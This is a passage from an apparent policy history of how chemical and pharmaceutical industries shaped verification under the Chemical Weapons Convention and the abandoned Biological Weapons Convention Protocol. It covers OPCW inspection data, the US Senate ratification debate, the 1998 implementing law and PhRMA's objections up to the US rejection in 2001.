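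The inspections found no uncertainties in 2024, though eleven left issues that needed further attention. Three teams travelled to plants that did not qualify for inspection, because of mistakes in the declarations. In 108 cases, more than half, the inspectors recommended that the declaration include more information, so they evidently read the declarations closely. But finding no uncertainties at 200 sites is only modest evidence about the thousands of sites they did not visit, and the strength of that evidence depends on whether a visit would have revealed a violation.

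The number of inspections has also fallen. The OPCW carried out 241 a year from 2015 to 2019, about 80 a year in the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic, and 200 in 2024. The OPCW (2025) budgeted for 210 in 2026 and 241 in 2027. India objected to the lower figure, and in *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025) its delegation urged the OPCW to make sure that the 241 inspections take place. India's call for more inspections is striking because it is a developing country with a large chemical industry, and some developing countries resisted wider inspections in 1991.

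Much of the shortfall comes from a lack of money and staff. Members have kept the OPCW's budget from growing in nominal terms, and 32 of them were behind on their contributions in November 2025. The organisation also has urgent work outside industry. Its special missions took 820 inspector-days in 2024, more than the 755 spent inspecting Schedule 2 plants.

The OPCW describes no theft of trade secrets in the confidentiality section of its report on 2024. This is reassuring for companies, but a firm whose process leaked might never learn how a competitor got it. The section does record ten cases in which member states mishandled confidential information, down from 25 the year before, and a high volume of cyberattacks, some of them aimed at particular members of staff. These incidents give companies reason to worry at least as much about government offices and hackers as about inspectors.

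### Whether the protections weaken the checks

The inspection rate is low mainly because of what governments will pay for. Critics of trade-secret protections have a stronger case about what happens during a visit, especially sampling. Only six of the 200 industry inspections in 2024 involved taking and analysing samples. The number had already fallen from 11 in 2015 to six in 2019, so the pandemic doesn't fully explain the decline. If inspectors sampled evenly across all types of plant, a site making unlisted chemicals would have about a one in a thousand chance each year of a visit with sampling.

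Without samples, inspectors depend on the equipment they can see, what staff tell them and the records they are allowed to read. A company that had made a small illegal batch in a research laboratory could show them the production plant next door, where nothing illegal had been made. Trade records help little, because the exporting and importing countries' figures disagreed for 567 of the 807 transfers of listed chemicals above the declaration threshold in 2023.

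Defenders of these protections usually argue that companies would not have accepted inspections without them. The negotiating history supports this, since the industry made the protection of trade secrets a condition of its cooperation. But some of the protections may no longer need to be as strong as they are. An analysis that reports only listed chemicals reveals little about a lawful product, so the OPCW could take many more samples without exposing many more secrets. The main drawbacks would be the added inspection time, equipment and interruptions to production. More sampling would make it riskier to produce a known poison, though it would still miss new ones.

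The International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA), which represents national chemical industry bodies, has shown no sign of turning against the treaty. At the treaty's 2018 review conference, van Sloten repeated the council's "unwavering support" for the treaty's object and purpose (*Statement René van Sloten on behalf of Marco Mensink*, 2018), and a letter from ICCA (2022) used the same phrase. The council says it speaks for an industry share of more than 90 percent of global chemical sales.

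A letter from ICCA (2023) also supports "efficient verification" and cooperation between governments and chemical companies. Efficiency can mean fewer wasted visits, such as the three to plants that did not qualify, which both governments and companies would welcome. It could also mean shorter or less intrusive visits, which companies would welcome more than inspectors would.

The council endorses the treaty as governments wrote it, so its members can still object if the OPCW goes beyond its remit of preventing chemical weapons and starts regulating the industry generally. This boundary already needs some care, because the OPCW's regular meetings with industry associations now cover cybersecurity and chemical safety as well as the treaty's inspections. Sharing advice on these subjects places little burden on companies, but a new duty to report on them or admit inspectors would add to their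 obligations. More sampling at declared plants would be easier to defend as part of the existing remit, because the treaty has always allowed it.

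## How industry affected ratification and national law

The CWC's inspection rules apply only in countries that have joined it. The treaty restricts trade with non-members, mainly to give them an economic reason to join, as Jonathan Tucker explained in the Harvard Sussex Program's *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (2007).

### Trade with non-members

Members had to stop supplying Schedule 1 chemicals to non-members when the treaty entered into force on 29 April 1997. After 28 April 2000 they also had to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. A member may still export Schedule 3 chemicals to a non-member, but the recipient must certify that the use is permitted, promise not to re-export the chemicals and name the final users. In 2002 members considered banning these exports too, but decided against it.

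Each government enforces the rules itself, and many have done so poorly. By 2007 fewer than half of the members had the export laws they needed. In 2004 a non-member obtained 184 tonnes of Schedule 2 chemicals despite the ban.

American negotiators had insisted on these penalties under Presidents Reagan and Bush to put pressure on hostile states that refused to join. But the treaty was to take effect 180 days after the 65th ratification, whether or not the United States had ratified it. After the 65th country ratified at the end of October 1996, American exporters knew when the penalties could begin to apply to them. If the Senate refused to ratify, American companies would avoid inspections but lose some of their trade with Germany, Japan, Britain and other members.

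### The estimate of lost sales

The CMA twice revised its estimate of what American companies stood to lose. In the autumn of 1996 the figure was as much as $600 million a year in exports. In March 1997 the association lowered its upper limit for lost sales to $227 million. Its president, Frederick Webber, corrected the figure again at a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing on 15 April, saying that a review of government and industry data showed the Schedule 2 ban would affect $500 million to $600 million in exports and imports combined.

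An estimate of lost sales should not include imports, although losing those imports would hurt American factories that need foreign ingredients. The White House did not make this distinction in its leaflet *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, which described "$600 million a year in sales" as at risk.

The committee's chairman, Jesse Helms, a Republican who opposed the treaty, raised a more serious objection. He said that one pesticide, amiton, accounted for more than half of the new figure, and that its buyers were mostly in countries that had not ratified. If so, those sales could continue as long as the United States also stayed out. If it joined, they would end in 2000 unless the buyers' governments joined too. Webber replied that the industry's major trading partners had all signed, but the trade rules depend on ratification. Webber promised the committee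 an analysis, which was not available when the hearing record went to print.

An estimate of what the industry would gain by joining should therefore have subtracted the Schedule 2 trade with countries likely to stay outside. Even the highest figure was about 1 percent of the industry's $60 billion in annual exports. Webber called it the tip of the iceberg. Germany had announced new restrictions on trade with non-members from 29 April, and he feared that other barriers would follow, though he could not say how much these would cost. Helms doubted that European governments would put up barriers against their own firms' American subsidiaries, since foreign companies owned a little under 30 percent of the CMA's members.

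Exporters also hoped the treaty would lead to looser export controls. Will Carpenter, who had led the CMA's work with the Geneva negotiators, had told the committee that an effective treaty could do this, and the CMA had joined a coalition letter supporting a House bill to reduce the controls. Webber said the CMA did not want to remove controls on weapons ingredients. When the Senate approved the treaty, it guarded against looser controls by requiring the President to report each year that the Australia Group, which coordinates its members' export controls, was still working effectively.

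### Supporters and opponents

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee had already recommended approval in 1996, with seven conditions and eleven declarations (*Senate Executive Report 104-33*, 1996). The full Senate did not vote that year, and the committee held new hearings in April 1997.

Webber brought a letter of support from about 40 members of the CMA's board, including executives of Dow, Monsanto, Occidental Petroleum and Bayer's American subsidiary. He told the senators that the industry had tested the inspection and record-keeping rules and that the treaty was "the right thing to do". The CMA had run seven full trial inspections at chemical plants, according to *Industry, business support CWC*, another White House leaflet.

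Other trade associations supported him. The Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association (SOCMA), which had 260 mostly small member companies, asked the Senate to ratify the CWC. So did the drug industry's PhRMA and the Biotechnology Industry Organization, which had more than 650 members, though drug companies later resisted inspections under the BWC.

The US Business and Industrial Council, which represented about 1,000 mostly family-owned firms, opposed the treaty. Its president, Kevin Kearns, accepted that a company could fill in the declaration form in two and a half hours, but said that finding out what to put on it might take hundreds of hours. He also feared fines of up to $50,000 for mistakes. He argued that small companies, unlike large ones, could not absorb such costs. The publisher Steve Forbes added that large firms might welcome the burden because it would keep smaller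 competitors out of the market.

The two sides disagreed about how many firms the treaty would affect. Forbes said it would affect up to 8,000, in industries as remote from weapons as cosmetics and ballpoint-pen ink. The administration expected about 2,000, of which more than 90 percent would only have to file a three-page form giving their location and a range for their output. About 140 would have to report in more detail.

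Several companies that complained had misunderstood the rules. Ultramar Diamond Shamrock, an oil refiner, expected to spend $500,000 a year reporting chlorine, ammonia, sulfuric acid and other substances. None of the substances it named is on a schedule or contains carbon, so the treaty required no reports on them. Wayne Spears, who owned a plastic pipe-fittings company with 1,100 employees, said that uncertainty about the treaty was holding up an expansion that would create at least 200 jobs. Senator Joseph Biden, the treaty's leading Democratic supporter on the committee, replied that Spears would face no inspections at all. This was true of routine inspections, but challenge inspections can take place at any site.

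Dixie Chemical, a Texas firm with about 200 employees, understood the treaty better. Its vice president, Ralph Johnson, supported the treaty's aim and did not mind the form. His company made small batches of specialty chemicals using methods it had developed itself. An inspector who watched one reactor could learn the temperature, pressure, catalyst and ingredients, and the secret would be permanently lost. Makers of bulk chemicals such as ethylene had less to lose, he said, because anyone could license their technology or read about it. His argument suggests that bigger staffs were not the only reason the CMA's largest members could accept inspections more easily.

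Johnson's risk was real but small. The treaty allowed no inspections of plants like his for the first three years. After that, it allowed at most 20 a year among the roughly 1,900 American sites making Schedule 3 or unlisted organic chemicals. If every site had the same chance, Dixie's chance of inspection would have been about 1 percent a year. SOCMA, whose members included many such firms, judged the treaty acceptable.

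Some companies appeared on both sides. At the hearing a witness read out a letter from the president of Sterling Chemicals, who had "serious misgivings" about trade secrets and expected to spend at least $200,000 preparing for an inspection. Webber pointed out that another Sterling executive had signed the CMA board's letter the day before.

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, also warned of costs to chemical companies, but its main objection was military. Its 1994 report by Theodor Rebarber, *The Chemical Weapons Convention: A Bad Deal for America*, called for a new treaty that would let the United States keep chemical weapons as a deterrent. No promise about trade secrets could have met that objection. The report also estimated that the OPCW would cost at least $500 million a year. Levy's *Clinton's Record On Chemical And Biological Arms Control* (1999) puts the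 organisation's average annual budget in its first years at about $65 million.

### The small-business federation

Opponents claimed during floor debate that the National Federation of Independent Business, the best-known small-business lobby, was against the treaty. Dan Danner, its vice president, told the Wall Street Journal in February 1997 that this was "100% incorrect" and that the federation now believed the treaty would not affect its members.

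The White House's *Business backs the CWC* printed Danner's words at the top of a page of endorsements, although he had only denied opposing the treaty and had not said that the federation supported it. Kearns thought the federation irrelevant, because most of its members were lunch counters, insurance agencies and other firms that handled no chemicals. He was right that its neutrality was weak evidence of what small manufacturers thought. But Danner's denial hurt the opponents, who had relied on the federation's name to claim that small business was on their side.

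### How much industry support mattered

The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect. Approval needed two-thirds of the senators voting, so the treaty would have failed if eight supporters had changed sides. Levy credits the chemical industry, respected military commanders and Senate leaders, but not the White House, arguing that it missed earlier chances to win approval without a fight.

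The industry's support made it hard to argue that the treaty would ruin the companies it regulated. Biden could say that chemicals made up 51 percent of manufacturing in his state, Delaware, and that no chemical maker there had told him the treaty was a bad idea. If the CMA had testified against the treaty, senators from other chemical-producing states would have had a strong reason to vote no.

But the CMA had backed a ban since 1978, and the Senate still took four years to approve the treaty after the United States signed it. The industry's support therefore cannot explain why the Senate approved it in 1997 and not before. The deadline was new, and it made the trade penalties an immediate threat.

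The administration and the treaty's supporters in the Senate also made promises to doubtful senators. William Reinsch of the Commerce Department told the committee that the government would keep its export controls, screen inspectors and obtain a warrant whenever a company refused entry. Biden described a planned condition that would require treaty amendments to come back to the Senate. These assurances mattered to senators such as Chuck Hagel, a Republican who said at the hearing that he would vote on national security and that commerce came second. The treaty would probably have failed without the industry's support, but it also needed the deadline and these promises to pass.

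### Foreign inspectors and the Constitution

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people and companies from unreasonable searches. For a routine inspection, the government can ask a judge for an administrative warrant, which does not require evidence of a crime. Challenge inspections were harder to fit into American law. Justice Department officials told the Senate in 1996 that if a private company refused entry, the government would need a criminal warrant. That requires probable cause, meaning good reason to believe that someone has broken the law.

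Kathleen Bailey, of the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, explained why this could be impossible. A state requesting a challenge inspection does not have to supply evidence that would satisfy an American judge, or name the exact site until 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country. If the United States let companies refuse, other governments could cite the example to keep inspectors out. If it forced companies to admit inspectors without a warrant, it would violate the Constitution.

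Biden answered that challenge inspections were not meant to be frivolous, so asking for a good reason was in keeping with the treaty's spirit. He also complained that opponents would object whichever choice the government made. Bailey agreed that she was making both objections and said both were true. Biden's answer protected American companies but did not resolve her concern about what Iran or Russia might do with the precedent.

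The Fifth Amendment raised a second problem, because it forbids the government to take private property without compensation. The judge Robert Bork had warned that inspectors might do this by collecting data and samples, and that a company could not have a foreign inspector punished for theft.

### The 1998 law

Congress dealt with these problems in the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*, which became law on 21 October 1998 as part of a large spending bill. The Act provides for warrants and forbids the government to require anyone to give up a constitutional right as a condition of receiving a federal contract or benefit. A defence contractor can therefore insist on a warrant without risking its business with the Pentagon.

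The Act also lets a company sue the United States if an inspector steals or leaks its secrets. The company must give a year's notice, during which the government tries to obtain redress through diplomacy. The company must then present enough evidence to support its claim, after which the government has to disprove it and cannot plead sovereign immunity, the rule that normally protects a state from lawsuits. The government must then impose sanctions for at least ten years on the inspector responsible and on any foreign company that knowingly encouraged the leak. The Act gave American companies a protection that the treaty does not provide, since the OPCW accepts no liability for its staff. It also gave the US government a financial reason to watch inspectors closely.

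Other provisions limit reporting on low concentrations of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals and on organic by-products in waste. These limits mainly benefit manufacturers, which would otherwise have to test and report on streams they do not sell.

Two further limits weaken the inspections. The first, still in the U.S. Code, lets the President refuse an inspection of any facility in the country if the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". Levy points out that this contradicts the treaty, which requires members to accept challenge inspections. The second forbids sending inspection samples to a laboratory outside the United States.

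Congress put both limits into the law, and the White House did not oppose them. The President's right to refuse inspections served the security agencies far more than companies. Bailey had complained that a government laboratory like hers, unlike a private firm, could not keep inspectors out by demanding a warrant. Some administration officials had wanted a limited right of refusal as early as 1991. No company or trade association asked for such a right at the April hearing.

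The sampling ban had support on both security and commercial grounds. Bailey described American trials in which scientists identified some of the secret ingredients of rocket propellant from soil and water taken outside the buildings where workers made it. Similar samples from outside a commercial chemical plant revealed its product and parts of its process. But she warned that a spy could carry off a sample in a device disguised as a ballpoint pen, which a ban on official shipments would not prevent. The Business and Industrial Council had already told the Senate that keeping the analysis in the United States was "not the answer". The CMA had said the treaty's own protections were sufficient.

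No state has requested a challenge inspection, so no President has had to refuse one. The sampling ban also matters less at plants making unlisted organic chemicals, where the host government could already keep samples from leaving. The greater danger is that other countries will copy these exceptions, since a government that wants to hide a weapons programme could claim the same right to refuse inspectors or keep samples in the country.

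### Late declarations and the draft rules

The United States should have declared its chemical industry within 30 days of the treaty's entry into force, by the end of May 1997. But the government could not require companies to report until it had a law and detailed rules. After the 1998 Act, President Clinton took until June 1999 to assign responsibilities to the agencies, and the Commerce Department published draft rules that July. The department issued an interim rule on 30 December that gave companies until 30 March 2000 to file, almost three years after the treaty's deadline.

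The delay shifted inspections to other countries. European governments protested that their companies had received nearly 60 percent of industry inspections in 1998. By mid-1999 the OPCW was running short of plants to visit. Its director-general expected only "a token rate" of industry inspections for the rest of the year, although his staff could have carried out two or three a week. Some members insisted that inspectors visit American plants before returning to plants elsewhere.

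American companies had wanted a treaty that spread inspections evenly, but for almost three years their European competitors were inspected and they were not. The advantage went mainly to makers and users of scheduled chemicals, because inspections of plants making unscheduled organic chemicals were not due to begin until April 2000. Levy blamed slow government and an inattentive administration, and found no sign that industry had resisted. The CMA had reason to want the rules finished, since its members had promised foreign customers that they would be reliable partners.

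The draft rules drew 18 submissions, mostly from large companies, trade associations and law firms. They total 213 pages, according to the department's index of comments. Dow wrote 93 of these pages, the CMA wrote 37, and SOCMA, the main group representing smaller chemical makers, wrote 16. Distillers, paper makers and oil refiners also commented. The page counts show who had the resources to study the rules closely, but they are a poor measure of influence.

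Some requests were about which plants and treaty annexes the rules covered. One respondent asked whether the rules covered government-owned plants that private companies leased. The department said they did if the company could decide how to use the plant, and changed the text to make this clear. Another respondent did not want treaty annexes approved after January 1993 to apply automatically, and the department answered that its rule covered only those in force on 29 April 1997.

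A third respondent asked for the registry number of every chemical covered, so that companies could look up their products. The department refused because the rules covered at least 25,000 chemicals and companies were developing new ones daily. A complete list would have helped small firms most, since a large company has chemists who can tell whether a product belongs to a listed family. When the department invited comments on the interim rule, it received only four, from Procter & Gamble, Goodyear, the CMA and SOCMA, according to its list of *Public Comments*.

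Britain passed its law in 1996, before the treaty took effect. British officials can require a company to supply the information they need (Tanzman and Kellman, 2000, *Collecting Information at the National Level for Declaration Under the Chemical Weapons*). A company that fails to comply without a reasonable excuse can be fined, and its directors can be liable if they agreed to the offence or allowed it through neglect. This approach gives officials more discretion and lets them start collecting data sooner. Congress instead wrote detailed protections for companies into the American law, which gave firms more certainty about their rights but left more for legislators and agencies to settle before anyone could file a declaration.

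## Why drug and biotechnology companies resisted biological inspections, 1994 to 2004

In 1997 PhRMA, the main US drug industry association, asked the Senate to approve the CWC. In the same period it was trying to keep routine visits out of the BWC Protocol, a planned agreement on biological weapons. Governments wanted the protocol to add the declarations and on-site checks that the 1972 BWC lacks. In September 1994 BWC members created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate it, and more than 50 countries joined the talks in Geneva. On 30 March 2001 the group's chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, released a complete draft with a compromise on every open issue. The United States rejected it four months later.

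The CWC was an awkward model for the Protocol because biological weapons need so little material. Tucker (1998), in *Strengthening the BWC*, pointed out that an army needs tons of sarin or mustard gas but only a few kilograms of dried anthrax bacteria. A 50-litre fermenter could grow enough agent for an arsenal within weeks, so output thresholds like those in the CWC would help little. Legitimate plants also hold dangerous material. To make a vaccine against botulinum toxin, a company first produces the toxin in large quantities and makes it harmless only late in the process.

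### Which sites would file declarations

Most negotiators agreed that countries should report every year on the sites best suited to weapons work, but they disagreed about which sites those were. Industrial countries did not want to declare large numbers of low-risk drug plants, and developing countries did not want to declare a disproportionate share of their own facilities.

Dando's *The Strengthened BTWC Protocol* examines what the July 1998 draft would have meant for companies. Governments had not yet agreed on much of the wording, which was still in square brackets. The draft covered biodefence programmes (work on protection against biological weapons), vaccine plants, laboratories that contain the most dangerous microbes, and sites working with listed agents. It also covered ordinary commercial production. A company that made medicines, pesticides or enzymes would have had to declare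 any plant with a fermenter larger than 300 litres, a figure still in brackets. Breweries and other makers of food, drink, soap and cosmetics were exempt.

Many questions on the draft form could be answered with just a yes or no, or a size range. Dando expected most countries to declare tens of sites, not hundreds, and estimated the worldwide total at 1,600 to 3,200.

The chairman's text of 2001 would have required less of industry than the last negotiated draft, according to the comparison in *The Composite Protocol Text* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001). Countries would have had to declare a high-containment laboratory (the second-strictest safety level) only if it had more than 100 square metres of working space and did certain kinds of work, such as making vaccines or genetically modifying a listed agent. They would still have had to declare vaccine plants, but certain plants that made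 other microbial products for public sale would have supplied only general information.

### Visits without an accusation

The early drafts had two main kinds of non-challenge visits, which did not accuse anyone of breaking the treaty. Random visits would check declarations at sites chosen at random. Clarification visits would resolve gaps or contradictions in a declaration. Australia, Canada, New Zealand, South Africa and most of Europe wanted both kinds. The United States and Japan opposed random visits because they thought these would burden companies and endanger trade secrets without catching a competent cheat. Russia also opposed them, as part of a wider effort to avoid intrusive inspections.

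The July 1998 draft limited each random visit to 48 hours and each team to four or six people, with both numbers still in dispute. It set no annual total for visits. Sweden had suggested 50 random visits a year, ten for each of five regional groups. The non-aligned countries, most of them developing, wanted to distribute visits according to the number of sites each country declared, which would have sent most of the teams to the West.

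Tóth kept random visits but limited them tightly. Brugger's *Executive Summary of the Chairman's Text* gives a ceiling of 120 visits of all kinds a year, half to three-quarters of them random. No country would receive more than seven random visits a year, and no site more than three in five years. The host would get 14 days' notice, decide how much the four visitors saw and operate any camera itself.

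The chairman's text even changed the purpose of these visits, from confirming that declarations were accurate to only increasing confidence in them. In *Allergic Reaction*, Barbara Hatch Rosenberg blamed the United States for this change. She chaired the biological weapons working group of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which campaigned for a strong Protocol.

The rules on clarification visits became firmer. Many non-aligned countries wanted these visits to be voluntary and limited to declared sites. Under the chairman's text, if a country did not offer a visit within 21 days of a request, the new organisation's Executive Council could vote to impose one, even at a site the country had failed to declare.

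Drug companies gained most from an exemption. Brugger writes in *Tóth Issues Draft BWC Protocol, Reactions in Geneva Mixed* that many large makers of drugs and antibiotics would have received no random visits until at least the first review conference, up to five years after the Protocol took effect. Other sites would rarely have received a visit. If the organisation had made 60 to 90 random visits a year among the 1,600 to 3,200 sites in Dando's estimate, each site would have had a 2 to 6 percent chance of a visit in a given year. The narrower rules of 2001 might have shortened the list of sites and raised that chance.

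### Investigations and the three-quarters vote

Investigations were for suspected violations. A field investigation would look into an alleged attack or a suspicious outbreak of disease, and a facility investigation would examine a particular site. Tóth used two rules for deciding whether an investigation would go ahead. Countries that most wanted to pursue cheats favoured the "red light" rule, which let an investigation proceed unless the council voted to stop it. The "green light" rule, favoured by countries more worried about abuse, required the council to vote in favour first.

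| Subject of the investigation | Rule in the chairman's text |
|---|---|
| Alleged attack on the requesting country's territory | Goes ahead unless three-quarters vote to stop it |
| Alleged attack on another country's territory | Goes ahead unless a simple majority votes to stop it |
| Suspicious outbreak on the requesting country's territory | Goes ahead unless two-thirds vote to stop it |
| Suspicious outbreak on another country's territory | Needs a simple majority in favour |
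| Suspect facility | Needs a simple majority in favour |

Companies cared most about the last rule. PhRMA wanted a stricter version, under which three-quarters of the council would have to find probable cause of a violation. On the 51-member council that Tóth later proposed, that would have required 39 votes, so 13 members could have blocked an investigation by voting against it or staying away. The Western group, with 12 seats, would have needed one more member. Under the CWC, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the council's 41 members vote to stop it.

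PhRMA argued that its rule would block frivolous requests. The industry also assumed that nobody could ever show probable cause against a legitimate commercial plant, so in practice its members would have been safe from investigation. But the rule would have required, before any visit, much of the evidence that investigators visit a site to collect. It would also have protected any guilty government with enough allies on the council. In January 1998 the US government proposed a simple majority, which Tóth adopted for suspect facilities. PhRMA therefore got the requirement that the council approve an investigation, but not the three-quarters vote.

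If an investigation went ahead, the host would have at least 12 hours' notice before the team entered the country. Up to 25 investigators could then spend 84 hours at the site. The host would have the final say on access and could refuse to let them take samples.

### The Russian visit to Pfizer

American drug companies had met foreign inspectors before the Protocol talks began. In 1991 the United States and Britain started exchanging visits with the Soviet Union because they suspected it of running a secret biological weapons programme, and in September 1992 they put the arrangement with Russia in writing. Western teams complained that their hosts kept them out of important areas. In February 1994 a Russian team visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana.

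In a 2007 article on the drug industry and the Protocol, Karen Winzoski found that the State Department had coordinated the Pfizer visit poorly, and that this made the industry warier of international inspections. Governments agreed to negotiate the Protocol only seven months after the visit.

The visit was a poor guide to visits under the Protocol. The visitors represented a rival government whose predecessor had hidden weapons work inside its own drug industry, whereas the Protocol's visitors would have been permanent staff of an international organisation, working under confidentiality rules. But companies would still have relied on American officials to protect them, and the Pfizer case gave them reason to doubt that those officials would do it well.

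### A trade secret that can reproduce

PhRMA's executive committee endorsed the aims of the BWC in May 1996 and accepted that a protocol could reduce the threat from biological weapons. The association then said in a White Paper that it would accept inspections only where a government had alleged a violation, and only if the inspected company could decide which information was secret.

Its main worry was that inspectors could take its members' valuable microbes. At a hearing in September 2000, published as the House Committee on Government Reform's *The Biological Weapon Convention* (2001), Roger Majak of the Commerce Department compared the chemical and biotechnology industries. In a chemical plant, the secret is often a catalyst or a production technique, which managers can fairly easily withhold from inspectors. A biotechnology company's secret may be in the genes of a living organism,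 and anyone who left with a sample could grow as much of it as they liked.

Tucker reports that the DNA sequences in the engineered microbe that makes human insulin have been valued at more than $1 billion. He does not say who made the estimate, and few strains could have been worth that much. But a small company might depend on a single strain, and losing it could ruin the company even if the strain were worth far less.

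The proposed rules protected companies' secrets by giving visitors no right to take samples. Under the 1998 draft, sampling could take place only if the company offered it, and the plant's own staff would do the work. The chairman's text allowed no sampling at all in non-challenge visits. These rules dealt with the largest risk, because visitors cannot learn the genes of the microbes in a fermenter by looking at it. Companies could protect visible secrets, such as process settings, through managed access, which the drafters copied from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

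Rosenberg added that drug plants already admitted the US Food and Drug Administration and regulators from importing countries, whose inspections were far more intrusive than Protocol visits would have been. This shows that companies could tolerate foreign inspectors, but they had a stronger reason to admit regulators, because they could not sell a drug if they kept the regulator out. Admitting Protocol inspectors would have brought them no new sales.

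### Reputation and paperwork

PhRMA also feared that a false accusation would ruin a company's reputation. Gillian Woollett, its assistant vice president for biologics and biotechnology, wanted governments to show a legitimate case before they could request even a clarification visit. The association thought hostile states might use such visits for espionage, or to retaliate for an inspection of their own sites.

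Dando answered that a well-regulated country could produce so much evidence of compliance that no accusation against one of its companies would be credible. The chairman's text also let the council punish a government that abused its right to request investigations. But neither fully answers Woollett's point, because an accusation can damage a company's reputation as soon as it becomes public, long before anyone rejects it.

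Random visits carry less stigma because being chosen at random doesn't imply wrongdoing, and companies already had some experience of routine inspections under the CWC. Jack Brock of the General Accounting Office told the September 2000 hearing about seven American companies that had been through one. All seven believed they had protected their secrets, and none thought it had suffered bad publicity. The companies that reported their costs had spent between about $6,000 and $107,000. The sample is small, and because none of the companies was under suspicion, their experience is better evidence for random visits than for clarification visits.

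The association also complained that the Protocol would lead to onerous regulations. The international burden looked light. Dando calculated that 100 visits and investigations a year would mean, on average, about one visit to an industrial or other non-defence site in each country every two years. The United States would have received more visits than average, but never more than seven random ones. The burden from national law was harder to predict, because Congress and the agencies would have written their own rules for companies, as they had for the CWC.

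### Whether visits would catch cheats

The White Paper argued that visits to declared sites were unlikely to detect or deter violations. Majak gave technical reasons that support this argument. Inspectors at a chemical plant can compare the materials that go in with the products that come out, but this does not work with organisms that multiply. A modern biological plant can also sterilise its equipment within hours, which removes the evidence.

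Supporters of the Protocol argued that visits would make a weapons programme harder to hide, though they did not expect visitors to find a weapon. They relied on the reasoning of Douglas MacEachin, a former CIA deputy director for intelligence. He argued that a government would prefer to hide a weapons programme inside a legitimate plant, where it could explain its equipment and purchases. If visitors might arrive at any declared plant, the government would have to move the work to a secret site, where it would need to hide all signs of activity and not just the purpose of the work.

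Visitors could also notice equipment or supplies that did not fit a plant's stated business. UN inspectors had done this in Iraq in the 1990s, when they audited records and found that the country could not account for 17 tons of imported culture medium, the nutrients used to grow bacteria.

But Iraq had lost a war, and the inspectors there had powers that no country would agree to in a negotiation. A team of four that could see only what its host allowed would have been much less likely to find a discrepancy like that. The exemption for large drug makers also left out, at least at first, many of the plants that MacEachin thought a cheat would want to use as cover.

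The replies to PhRMA's objections conflicted with one another. Banning sampling protected the companies' microbes, but it also made visits less likely to reveal anything, which strengthened the argument that visits were not worth the trouble. A Protocol with stronger powers would have answered the doubts about detection but revived the fear of theft.

### The joint paper with the Federation of American Scientists

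Despite these disagreements, the industry and the Protocol's supporters had much in common. In August 2000, *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*, by Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, set out a shared position. Its seven authors came from committees of PhRMA and FAS, and included Woollett, Rosenberg and employees of the drug companies Merck and Glaxo Wellcome.

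FAS and the industry both supported annual declarations, challenge investigations and managed access. They disagreed about non-challenge visits, which FAS considered essential. The industry did not think these visits were valuable enough to justify the risk to its secrets and reputation.

Most of the paper is about the law that Congress would have to pass if the United States joined. It proposes that the managers of a private site, not government officials, should decide what visitors could see. Owners would help prepare the declarations on their plants and approve them before the government sent them abroad. Companies could also comment on proposed inspectors, who would have to sign confidentiality agreements based on normal commercial terms.

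Congress could have granted these requests without reopening the negotiations in Geneva. The paper said that granting them would encourage further industry support for the Protocol, so PhRMA was evidently bargaining over terms and not rejecting every form of inspection. But PhRMA risked little by supporting challenge investigations, because it expected legitimate companies never to face one. Giving site managers control over access would also have let the inspected company judge what the inspectors needed to see.

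PhRMA was less willing to argue its case in public. It declined an invitation to the House hearing the following month, where the subcommittee's chairman, Christopher Shays, complained of its "timidity".

### The American rejection

The US government had been divided from the start. The Defense, Energy and Commerce departments wanted limited inspections that would protect military sites, biodefence work and company secrets, while the National Security Council's staff wanted more intrusive ones. For three years the American delegation had no agreed position on the main questions. PhRMA representatives met the council's staff in September 1997 and pressed for an agreed position, but only a confrontation with Iraq over weapons inspections forced a compromise, in January 1998. The government then opposed random visits and supported compulsory clarification visits. It had not consulted PhRMA,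 which criticised the compromise.

After George W. Bush took office in 2001, his administration reviewed the policy and reportedly found 38 substantive problems with the chairman's text. China called the text "discriminatory", Russia found parts of it unacceptable, and Iran, Cuba and Pakistan complained about its treatment of export controls, but none of them rejected it outright.

*The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) reports that on 23 and 24 July, statements on behalf of more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating countries supported using Tóth's text to finish the negotiations. On 25 July the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the text even with changes. He said it would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.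 The administration also feared the text would weaken export controls.

The group could adopt a protocol only by consensus, so the American decision ended the protocol's chances that year. The session closed on 17 August without agreement even on a report of the group's work, as the *CBW Conventions Bulletin* recorded the next month in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*.

### Who was responsible

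Reporters asked Mahley that day whether drug and biotechnology companies had lobbied for the decision. He replied that attributing the decision to them was "incorrect", according to International Information Programs' *Transcript* (2001). He said that every agency had judged whether the text met American security aims at an acceptable cost, and that the cost to the drug industry was one component of that.

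Rosenberg reports that Mahley had proposed and directed the review, so he was defending a policy he had helped to make. His position on trade secrets had also changed. In September 2000 he told Congress that CWC inspections showed confidential information could be protected, and that he was confident of achieving equal protection for biological sites. Ten months later he said that the text's procedures did not adequately protect such information, although the text was in several ways less intrusive than the CWC.

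The security agencies had their own reasons for opposing the Protocol. Winzoski found that the Pentagon and the CIA were both doing secret biodefence research that the Protocol could have exposed. Susan Koch of the Defense Department had told the House hearing that declarations must not reveal gaps in American biodefence, and that the department planned to spend well over $5 billion on chemical and biological defence from 2002 to 2007. According to Rosenberg, American negotiators had insisted on loopholes that limited the declaration of biodefence sites. The *Bulletin*'s editorial urged the United States to consider which of its biodefence activities were compatible with the BWC and what about them really needed to be secret.

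Rosenberg accused US officials of encouraging companies to criticise the Protocol so that the officials could hide their own objections behind the industry's. This is plausible, because the same limits on inspectors' access and sampling would have protected both drug plants and military laboratories. She also noted that European drug companies, often parts of the same multinationals as the US companies, had worked with their governments on policies that supported the Protocol. But she was a committed advocate, and she did not name any of the officials she accused.

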